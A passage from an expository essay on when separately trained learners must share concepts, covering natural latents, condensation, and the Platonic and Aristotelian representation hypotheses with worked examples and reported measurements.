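Nozick accepted that his definition could not by itself settle which transformations are admissible. He thought that scientists find the objective facts and the admissible transformations together, using each to correct the other and starting from the invariances that evolution has equipped us to notice. The history of physics gives this view some support. Length is invariant under Newtonian transformations, but physicists stopped regarding it as an intrinsic property of a rod when the evidence favoured Einstein's transformations over Newton's. So the choice of transformations is not arbitrary, and evidence can change it.

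But evidence can help only if the learner can collect the right kind. With only unlabelled pictures of Gaussian discs, a learner has no reason to exclude the 45-degree rotation, so brightness is not an objective variable. A dimmer would give the learner a reason to exclude the rotation, if it assumes that a single control should correspond to a single variable.

Lopez-Paz suggests that a language model could propose the transformations itself. It would answer a medical question from the perspectives of, say, a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist, and keep what the answers have in common. This might expose mistakes that depend on how someone framed the question. He grants that it would not expose an error that runs through the whole training corpus, and that finding one would take other models, outside sources or experiments.

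## When must two learners that predict alike share their concepts?

We can look for concepts that every learner with the same predictions must have, perhaps under a different name, instead of deciding which transformations are admissible. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, raises the possibility that an alien mind could have concepts we could not express in ours. It presents two recent theories, natural latents and condensation, as first answers to whether such a mind could predict the world as we do.

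Both theories apply to learners of any design, whereas the proof that language models with identical predictions have linearly related embeddings works only if both models end in the same kind of layer. But the theories require the learners to agree on how to divide up what they observe, as well as on their predictions.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe two quantities *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the states of two lamps or the two halves of a long recording. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values, but Alice explains the observations with a latent variable *L* and Bob with a latent variable *M*. *L* and *M* may be completely different.

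A latent *mediates* between the observables if they are independent given its value:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *m*) = P(*x*₁ | *m*) P(*x*₂ | *m*).

Each lamp in Model A copies the hidden switch separately, so the lamps are independent given the switch's state. This means the switch mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell require both learners' latents to mediate, because a latent that fails to do so leaves part of the connection between the observables unexplained. The independence has to hold only in the learner's model, not in the process that actually produces the observations.

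A latent is *redundant* if either observable alone determines its value, so that *L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. For example, we can usually tell a bicycle's colour from any small patch of its frame.

A *natural latent* both mediates and is redundant. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a simple example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and a computer then chooses each of three words at random from that topic's list. The animal list is "cat" and "dog", and the tool list is "hammer" and "saw". Any one word reveals the topic, so the topic is redundant. Once we know the topic, one word gives no information about the others, so the topic also mediates.

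### Why Bob must have Alice's concept

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediator Bob uses. To prove this, suppose that Bob's latent has the value *m*, and let *q* be the probability, given *m*, that *f*₁(*X*₁) equals some value *r*. Since *f*₂(*X*₂) always equals *f*₁(*X*₁), it also has probability *q* of being *r*, and so does the event that both are *r*. But *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *m*, so the probability that both are *r* is *q* × *q*. Therefore

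*q* = *q*²,

which means that *q* is 0 or 1. Given *m*, Alice's latent can have only one value, so anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob is free to use *X*₁ itself as his latent. *X*₁ mediates trivially, because once its value is known, it can't vary with *X*₂. So if Alice's latent is a function of every mediator, it must be a function of *X*₁ and, by the same argument, of *X*₂, which is what redundancy means.

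If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two can differ only in how their values are labeled. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant latent, since it contains every other redundant latent. Suppose Bob reads *X*₁ and keeps only a summary for predicting *X*₂. If the summary omits nothing relevant, it mediates, so it must contain Alice's natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell think this is why very different learners might arrive at the same concepts, although their theorems do not show that any particular learner will use a natural latent on its own.

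The main physical example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, we can determine the temperature quite precisely from any sizeable chunk, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are almost independent once we know the temperature. Any later theory that predicts both chunks equally well and explains the connection between them must therefore contain something that determines the temperature. This could help scientists identify concepts that will survive a change of theory, even to one nobody has thought of yet.

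### How many lamps does a concept need?

The switch in Model A mediates but is not redundant. When lamp 1 is on, the switch is up with probability 0.887, so a learner that sees only this lamp remains unsure. We can measure what remains by the *conditional entropy*, the average log loss of the best possible prediction of the switch from the lamp:

H(switch | lamp 1) = −0.887 log₂ 0.887 − 0.113 log₂ 0.113 ≈ 0.51 bits.

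The uncertainty is 1 bit before the learner sees any lamp, so one lamp removes only about half of it. Alice therefore has no guarantee that Bob shares her concept of the switch, and if Bob uses Model B, he does not share it. His only latent is then lamp 1, which mediates but leaves the same 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the switch.

More lamps would reduce the uncertainty about the switch. Suppose Alice and Bob observe ten lamps, each of which copies the switch at this rate, and divide them into two blocks of five. The majority of the lamps in a block matches the switch 98.8% of the time, and each block leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty.

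The theorem has an approximate version for such cases. If the observables leave ε₁ and ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

H(*L* | *M*) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃,

where ε₃ is the information that the observables still give about each other once we know Bob's latent. This is zero if Bob's latent mediates exactly.

| Each observable is | Uncertainty it leaves about the switch | Most that Bob's latent can leave |
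|---|---|---|
| one lamp | 0.51 bits | 1.02 bits |
| a block of three lamps | 0.17 bits | 0.33 bits |
| a block of five lamps | 0.06 bits | 0.12 bits |

For single lamps the bound is useless, because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty. For blocks of five, any latent Bob uses to explain the connection between the blocks must almost completely reveal the switch position. A longer record of the original two lamps would not achieve this, because each moment has its own switch position and only two lamps to reveal it.

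Psychologists have a similar result about tests. According to *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020), Ellis and Junker showed in 1997 that if a test has infinitely many questions, we can use the answers alone to define the latent trait it measures. Roughly, the trait is whatever we can still learn from the answers after discarding any finite number of them.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly because of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of 0.5. Using 0.058 for both batches, they conclude that the bias determines the first batch's majority to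 within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

The redundant quantity in this calculation is the majority, not the bias. If Carol wanted to know the bias to three decimal places, she would still have about six bits of uncertainty after 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin. The guarantee therefore covers only a coarse version of the concept "bias", and the more precisely Alice defines her concept, the more data each observable must contain.

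### When do natural latents exist?

An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of *X*₁ always equals some feature of *X*₂ and the observables have no other connection. The lamps don't meet this condition because every combination of their states can occur, so only constant features always match.

Péter Gács and János Körner studied this situation in the 1970s and showed that two variables can be "highly correlated and yet have nothing explicitly in common" (*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, 2015). *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) compares their measure with two others, which we can calculate for the lamps and for two of Kirchner's words.

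| | Two lamps | Two words |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the features that always match | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information, which one observable gives about the other | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Least information about the observables that a mediator can carry | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |

The numbers never decrease from top to bottom, and they are equal exactly when the matching features mediate, that is, when a natural latent exists. The switch in Model A carries 0.71 bits about the lamps, which is the least a mediator can carry but still more than the lamps have in common.

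Most interesting natural latents are therefore approximate. Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a looser kind of redundancy, which requires only that once we know one observable, the other adds nothing about the latent. Such a *stochastic* natural latent can include random noise that neither observable reveals. They thought they had proved that wherever one exists, an ordinary natural latent exists too, with errors at most nine times as large, but the proof was flawed. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a computer-checked proof for two observables with a factor of 1,771, which commenters soon reduced to 96. The best possible factor is at least 1.948. With a factor of 96, errors that total 0.01 bits could grow to 0.96 bits, so the result doesn't yet guarantee much for a concept with two equally likely values, which holds only 1 bit of information.

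### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a world model usually has many latents, and each may concern only some of the observables. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* deals with such systems.

Demski (2025), in the review *Condensation*, compares condensation to running an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, it is best to put the equations in one notebook with both tags. Otherwise, the clerk would have to fetch the equations twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

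In the theory itself, the notebooks are latents and the questions are observables. There is one latent Λₛ for each set *S* of observables, though most of them can be empty, and the latents that have an observable in their tag must together determine it. The *conditioned score* for a set *Q* of observables is

score(*Q*) = Σ H(Λₛ | all latents whose tags contain *S* and more),

where the sum runs over every *S* that overlaps with *Q*. The conditions are there because a clerk can use the more general notebooks to interpret the more specific ones. The score is never less than H(*Q*), the entropy of the observables in *Q*, and a condensation is *perfect* if the two are equal for every *Q*.

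Kirchner's three words show how the score works. They contain 4 bits of information, one bit for the topic and one for the choice of each word.

| Words in the question | Entropy | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | Each word stored whole | Everything in one file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
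| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Only the first arrangement is perfect. The single file compresses all three words as well as possible, but we have to read all of it to answer a question about one word. Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect this extra reading, since it measures only total length.

If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables, their latents must correspond. For any set *S* of observables, Alice's latents whose tags include every member of *S* together determine Bob's, and vice versa.

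The reason is the same as for natural latents. In a perfect condensation, each observable alone determines every latent that has it in its tag, so either word 1 or word 2 alone determines Alice's bundle for the two words. In Bob's condensation, the latents that help determine word 1 are independent of those that help determine word 2, given the latents that help determine both. The two words are therefore independent given Bob's bundle for them, so his bundle must determine Alice's. The same argument extends to larger sets by adding one observable at a time.

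The agreement covers bundles of latents, not individual latents. Suppose Alice's latent for word 1 records whether the word is first or second on its topic's list. Bob's records whether the word belongs to the pair "cat" and "saw" or the pair "dog" and "hammer". Both condensations are perfect, since each latent identifies the word once we know the topic. But without the topic, Bob's latent gives no information about Alice's. Condensation therefore does not exclude "cat or saw", which is the same kind of concept as "grue".

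### Imperfect condensations

A more realistic example has 36 points on a plane. They form four clusters in two groups, and all the clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the diagonals. A good condensation has a latent for the shape, with all 36 points in its tag. It also has a latent for each group's centre, each cluster's centre and each point's deviation.

Other models could predict the points equally well. One might generate them in sequence, basing each point on all the earlier ones. Everything that influenced the earlier points then helps to determine the last one, so answering a question about the last point takes as much work as answering one about all of them. A network that turns one random vector into all 36 points requires that much work for a question about any small set of points.

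Even the good condensation isn't perfect, because one point only roughly locates the centre of its cluster. Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem* covers imperfect condensations, where some of the information in one of Alice's concepts may be in neighbouring concepts of Bob's. The theorem therefore lets us choose a somewhat larger set of Bob's latents, and it puts an upper limit on the uncertainty about Alice's that remains once we know that set. The limit is a sum of two kinds of error, which are the uncertainty about Alice's latents that remains once we know certain observables and the extent to which Bob's latents depart from the independence they would have in a perfect condensation.

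This makes the agreement between natural latents a special case. We can turn a natural latent into a condensation by tagging it with every observable and giving each observable a separate latent for whatever is left over. The errors at most double. Conversely, we can pool all the latents in a condensation that concern more than one observable. The pooled latent mediates between the observables, but we may need all the observables except one to recover it. In the clustering example, we can't estimate the centres of all four clusters from a single point, but we can estimate them fairly well from any 35 points.

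Requiring a single observable to reveal a concept is often too strict. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, defines an *almost perfect* condensation, in which any sufficiently large set of the observables in a latent's tag reveals that latent. His example is a collection of dice with unknown biases, where each observation might be the sum of two dice. One sum gives little information about either die's bias, but many sums that involve the same die reveal its bias. If the tags of different latents also differ enough, the latents of two almost perfect condensations match one to one. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) connects this definition to the original one by proving that a low conditioned score implies all of its conditions except the limit on the number of latents.

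Some systems have no good condensation. Suppose there are three lamps, an even number of them are always on, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. Any two lamps are independent, so they share no information that a latent could store for both. We therefore have to store each lamp's state separately, which takes 3 bits, although the three states together contain only 2 bits of information.

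Other systems have many good condensations that do not match one to one. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, in which a particle moves one step left or right at each moment. Alice might summarise a walk of 1,000 steps by the particle's position at step 500, then add the positions at steps 250 and 750, and so on. Bob might start from step 450 and divide the rest differently. Both have latents with exactly the right independence, because the particle's past and future are independent given its position at any moment.

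But Bob has no single variable for Alice's position at step 500. His position at step 450 predicts it with a typical error of about 7 units, and adding his position at step 510 reduces the error to about 3. So each of Alice's variables can be approximated from a few of Bob's, and vice versa. Physicists face a similar question about magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, where there are regions within regions at every scale. Physicists can average over the small regions in different ways, and Eisenstat considers it an open problem how closely the resulting variables must correspond.

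### Dividing up the observations

The three lamps also show how much natural latents depend on the choice of observables. If Alice treats lamps 1 and 2 as one observable and lamp 3 as the other, the state of lamp 3 is an exact natural latent. We can read it directly from lamp 3 or work it out from the other two, since the total must be even. It also trivially mediates between the two observables. If Bob groups lamps 2 and 3 together, his exact natural latent is the state of lamp 1. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about all three lamps, but their latents are independent of each other.

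Wentworth and Lorell say they assume that learners divide their observations into the same variables, and that they usually think of the two observables as separate in time or space. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes both theories as using agreement about a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, to show that learners will share more abstract concepts too. But Demski points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them.

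Even the size of the observables can affect which concepts a learner posits. In the algorithmic version of condensation, which uses program length in place of entropy, a learner that treats each coin flip as a separate observable has no reason to posit a bias. Recording a flip takes at least one bit, however biased the coin, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record. The bias becomes useful only if each observable contains several flips.

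Kirchner ran into the same difficulty when computing the score for features of small language models, with positions in a text as the observables. Some features improved the score on the openings of children's stories, including one that responded to "once upon a time there was a", but none did on random passages from the web. Nothing reliably connects the third and seventh positions of a random passage, so Kirchner does not conclude that such passages have no shared concepts, and suggests that grammatical units might be better observables. Kirchner did not test whether different condensations agree.

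The choice of observables can help a learner pick out brightness in the pictures of discs, as the dimmer did. If the observables are the left and right halves of the picture, both brightness and size can be determined from either half, so together they form a natural latent. The rotated pair of variables contains the same information, so it is also a natural latent. If the observables are instead two small patches that always lie inside the disc, the natural latent is brightness alone, because size doesn't affect the patches. The learner can then prefer brightness to the rotated variables, but only because it divided the picture into patches rather than, say, sums of brightness and size.

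### Learners that almost agree

The theorems also assume that both learners make exactly the same predictions about the observables. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* shows why this matters with the example of a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, so its output equals its input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and its output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's approximate natural latent is the whole message, but Bob's is empty, because input and output are almost independent in his model.

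The two learners' latents differ by a million bits, but the KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction. A learner would need only that much evidence to switch from one view to the other. We can make the latents as precise as we like and the gap between them much larger than the divergence by using more bits and a smaller probability.

Alice and Bob probably don't "almost agree", though, because once they have seen the input, Alice is nearly certain of the output and Bob has no idea. One commenter on the post argues that the two live in very different worlds, so their concepts ought to differ. That seems right, but it implies that KL divergence is a poor measure of how similar two learners' predictions are, just as it was for classifiers with different embeddings. The post also describes how to construct natural latents by resampling each observable given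 the others. Latents constructed this way are similar when the predictions are similar, but the proven bound is weak and gets worse as the number of observables grows.

### Agreement and correspondence

When the theorems apply, they prove that one learner's concept is a function of another's, but this function may be very hard to find or compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) warns that one-to-one translations can be trivial, since one exists between lists of *n* real numbers and lists of *m* real numbers for any *n* and *m*. A translation between natural latents is more constrained, because it has to give the right answer about each observation. But Bob could still store Alice's concept in a form that nobody could decode in practice.

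Agreement between learners does not guarantee that their concepts correspond to the world. Suppose that Alice and Bob both find a natural latent behind the two blocks of five lamps. They can translate each other's variables almost perfectly and need not worry that the concept is an artefact of one learner's design. But the hidden cause may still be a timer rather than a switch, because the theorem uses only the probabilities of the lamps' states.

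An exact natural latent is a function of each observable, so its value contains no information beyond what the learners could already see. The statistician Brian Everitt made a more general complaint in 1984, quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), that a latent variable cannot amount to more than what the model specifies and the observations already contain. For natural latents this is close to a theorem, but it is also why two learners can agree about them. Whether such a variable can still refer to a hidden cause is a separate question.

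Learners can also agree because they make the same mistake. If a faulty recorder copies the first block's readings into the second, Alice and Bob will both find that the blocks always match. The whole pattern of the first block is then an exact natural latent, and they may both take it for a feature of the wiring. The theorem still holds, because they make the same predictions about their recordings, but their shared concept describes the recorder rather than the wiring.

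Demski reports that Eisenstat regards Wentworth's theory as too objective, because it suggests that there is a universally correct way to represent things. Eisenstat prefers to speak of what different learners have in common, which philosophers call *intersubjective*. But Demski notes that Eisenstat's mathematics does not match this preference, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from differences in how a learner encodes them. The two views are compatible if "correct" means correct for a given choice of observables. Once that choice and the probabilities are fixed, Alice and Bob cannot decide for themselves what the natural latent is. But neither the choice nor the probabilities have to match how the world is structured.

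## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representation?

Natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two learners must share concepts. Real networks rarely meet those conditions exactly, but researchers can measure how similarly two networks organise the same inputs. The most informative comparison is between a network trained only on images and one trained only on text, because they share no observables.

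### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained for different goals and on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In their analogy, pictures and texts are like shadows of the same events, so a network that learns from either should come to represent the events themselves.

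In the "Anna Karenina scenario", named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects the world itself. Networks could share a representation that does not reflect the world, for instance if they had all learned from the same distorted sample.

An idealised learner shows what a statistical model of reality might be. Suppose it trains on pairs of things that occur together, and gives two things *x* and *x*′ the similarity

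*K*(*x*, *x*′) = *t* log [*P*(*x*′ | *x*) / *P*(*x*′)] + constant,

where *t* is a setting of the training method. A dog and a lead get a high similarity, because the presence of one makes the other much more likely. If pictures and captions record the same events one for one, these probabilities are the same for both, and two ideal learners arrive at the same *K*.

Huh and colleagues conjecture that larger networks and more diverse data and tasks drive the convergence. A representation that has to serve many tasks must meet many demands, so fewer representations should qualify, and a large network is more likely to be able to express one that does. As evidence, they surveyed earlier examples and compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They report that the distances between these items become more similar across the models as the models get larger.

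### Two measures of similarity

We can't compare two networks coordinate by coordinate, since even networks with identical predictions can have differently rotated embeddings. Researchers instead compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. Suppose that two networks represent six pictures by a single number each:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
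| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of each input's *k* nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. With *k* = 1, the overlap here is 1, because both networks place the cat next to the dog, the car next to the truck and the oak next to the pine.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs at once. We shift each network's vectors so that their average is zero, then take the inner product of every two inputs. This gives a table of numbers *K*ᵢⱼ for one network and *L*ᵢⱼ for the other, and

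CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other, so rotating a representation or enlarging it evenly makes no difference. For networks with a single coordinate, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, so in the example it is (201.5/401.5)² ≈ 0.25. Both networks group the pictures into the same three pairs, but they arrange the pairs differently.

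The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis came mainly from neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues themselves found only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA.

### Similarity by chance

CKA can be high even for unrelated representations. If a network has many more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are nearly all at right angles to one another. Both tables then look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this chance similarity grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, a ratio that reached 8 in the comparisons they re-examined. Larger networks therefore look more alike just because they are wider.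 Neighbour overlap has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* inputs, whatever the network's width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Deeper networks can also appear more similar by chance. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers to compare, while a 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768. The best of 768 scores will usually be higher than the best of 100, even if all the scores are noise.

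Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture has a random one.
2. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold *c* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score *s* with (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or with zero if *s* is below *c*.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's capability.

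| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another global measure | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The global trend mostly disappeared, but the similarity in which inputs were neighbours remained. The distances between those neighbours did not match across networks, even at short range. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are represented near which others. They present it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, because networks that shared a whole geometry would also share neighbourhoods.

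### More pictures, fewer shared neighbours

A picture's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only a few cars, any two networks that recognise cars will give a car the same neighbours, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

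Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by keeping the original pictures as queries and searching for their neighbours in much larger collections. They used the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours compared | Overlap with 1,024 items | Overlap with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Even in the small collection, the two models shared only one or two of every ten neighbours, and in the large one they shared fewer than one in a hundred, though this is still far above chance. Two language models, or two vision models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so the test can detect agreement where it exists. When Koepke and colleagues set *k* to 1% of the items, the overlap between pictures and text also stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude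 that vision and language models share broad categories, and that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is really this coarse structure.

They also checked whether the trend with capability had continued, using 55 language models that included recent ones. It had not continued when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less well than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary next-word prediction. They held the vision side fixed, so the results do not show what would happen if language and vision models improved together.

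To test whether the captions had been too short to convey what was in the pictures, the team used captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into object classes. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then CKA had reached 83–92% of its value for pairs of vision models. A stricter measure, the rank correlation between the two models' lists of all pairwise distances, reached only 51–58%.

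Language models agreed closely with one another about which photographs within a class were most alike, with rank correlations of 0.94–0.98, and vision models also agreed with one another. The remaining gap between the two kinds of model therefore seems to come from a consistent difference in how they rank these similarities, rather than from vagueness in either kind.

### Relations and distances

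*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Neighbour overlap is a local measure and CKA is a global one, but they also differ in that neighbour overlap depends only on *which* inputs are neighbours, while CKA depends on numerical distances. Either difference could explain the contrast that Gröger and colleagues found.

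To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the example with six pictures, both trees link the cat to the dog, the car to the truck and the oak to the pine. Network A's tree also links the dog to the car and the truck to the oak, while network B's tree links the truck (at 1) to the cat (at 10) and the dog to the oak. The trees share three of their five links, so the overlap is 0.6.

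In the same 204 pairs of models, calibrated tree overlap rose with capability, much as neighbour overlap did. The correlation between the two measures was 0.968. You and colleagues then made both measures sensitive to distance, by giving each shared link the weight

exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / τ),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ is stricter.

| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
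|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller τ lowers every weight. More importantly, the trend with capability also flattened as τ fell, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that networks converge on relations at both scales, but much less on distances.

### Tests of different strength

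Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions because their tests differ in strength. Two networks that agree on all distances must agree on the order of those distances, and two that agree on the order must agree on neighbours and spanning trees, but the reverse does not hold. Neither neighbours nor trees determine the other, so the tests form a branching structure called a lattice.

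The *Lattice Representation Hypothesis* describes what two networks share by the whole set of tests they pass. The idealised learners behind the Platonic hypothesis would pass the strongest test, but the evidence for the hypothesis comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

This view makes the overlap between the spanning trees less impressive. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and all three shared links in the example are of this kind. In real pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. Shi and colleagues found that the other links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but could not establish that this matching improved with size.

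They attribute the collapse in larger collections at least partly to a change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. In their measurements, each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third for pairs of vision and language models, by 14% for pairs of vision models, and by under 1% for language models that differed only in their random starting point. Scale therefore matters, but vision and language models do disagree more at close range.

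Their most important objection is about the lost trend in CKA. Calibration subtracts a threshold, which is the chance level for the best-matching pair of layers. The layers with the highest chance level set this threshold, even if the real match is between other layers. Suppose a small model has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a score of 0.55 but a threshold of 0.35 because of one very high-dimensional layer. Their calibrated scores are 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 and 0.20/0.65 = 0.308, so calibration makes the larger model seem less similar. Shi and colleagues measured how CKA with vision models changed with size in four families of language models, on a scale from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

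| Family | Trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

That is a fair conclusion, but the new results are not firm evidence for global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, which the researchers had not expected. The trends also depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing networks, and removing this step changed the BLOOMZ trend halfway through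 the network from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

Shi and colleagues also examined why networks might share relations but not distances. They proved that, in an idealised setting, two common training objectives produce the same order of distances but different values. If one learner gives two pairs of inputs the squared distances 0.5 and 1, the other might give them 1.26 and 1.73. Both learners place the second pair further apart, but its squared distance is twice that of the first pair for one learner and about 1.4 times for the other.

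Real networks differ by more than this kind of stretching. For vision and language models, allowing any order-preserving stretch explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement than a linear rescaling did. In small image networks with the two objectives, all 64 pairs differed even in which items were neighbours.

### Translating without a dictionary

All these comparisons rely on knowing which caption belongs to which picture. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, the first method that learns to translate one model's text embeddings into another's without paired examples. The two sets of embeddings had no texts in common, and the method had no access to the models that produced them.

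The translator has an input adapter and an output adapter for each model, with a shared network between them. To translate from model 1 to model 2, it applies

*F*₁ = *B*₂ ∘ *T* ∘ *A*₁,

where *A*₁ converts an embedding from model 1 into a common format, *T* is the shared network and *B*₂ converts the result into an embedding for model 2. Training imposes two main requirements, as *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) explains. An embedding that goes to the other model's space and back must end up where it started, and embeddings from the two sources must be indistinguishable in the common format. For the latter, the method uses adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell them apart.

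The round trip alone can't identify the right translation, because any wrong rotation followed by its inverse also returns each embedding to where it started. The method also needs the embeddings to form clouds with a distinctive shape that is similar in both models. It would fail if the clouds were round, like the Gaussian brightness and size of the discs. A successful translation is therefore stronger evidence of shared structure than a high score on paired data.

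Jha and colleagues report that their translated embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the true ones, for models that differ in architecture, size and training data. For example, they translate between GTR and GTE, two text models with different architectures. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), pursues the same goal with linear transformations, the kind that relate the embeddings of models with identical predictions.

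Koepke and colleagues caution that such matching results come from restricted settings and do not carry over to realistic collections of pictures and text. Their main example is an experiment that matched images to words using data sets of about a hundred classes. Their criticism does not count much against vec2vec, because vec2vec translates between text models, and their own tests found substantial agreement between networks that learn from the same kind of data. But vec2vec supports only a common structure for text, not one that text and pictures share.

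### What could make networks alike?

Shared architecture may explain more of the similarity between networks than one would expect. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions of the same models, whose weights were still random.

| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
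| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

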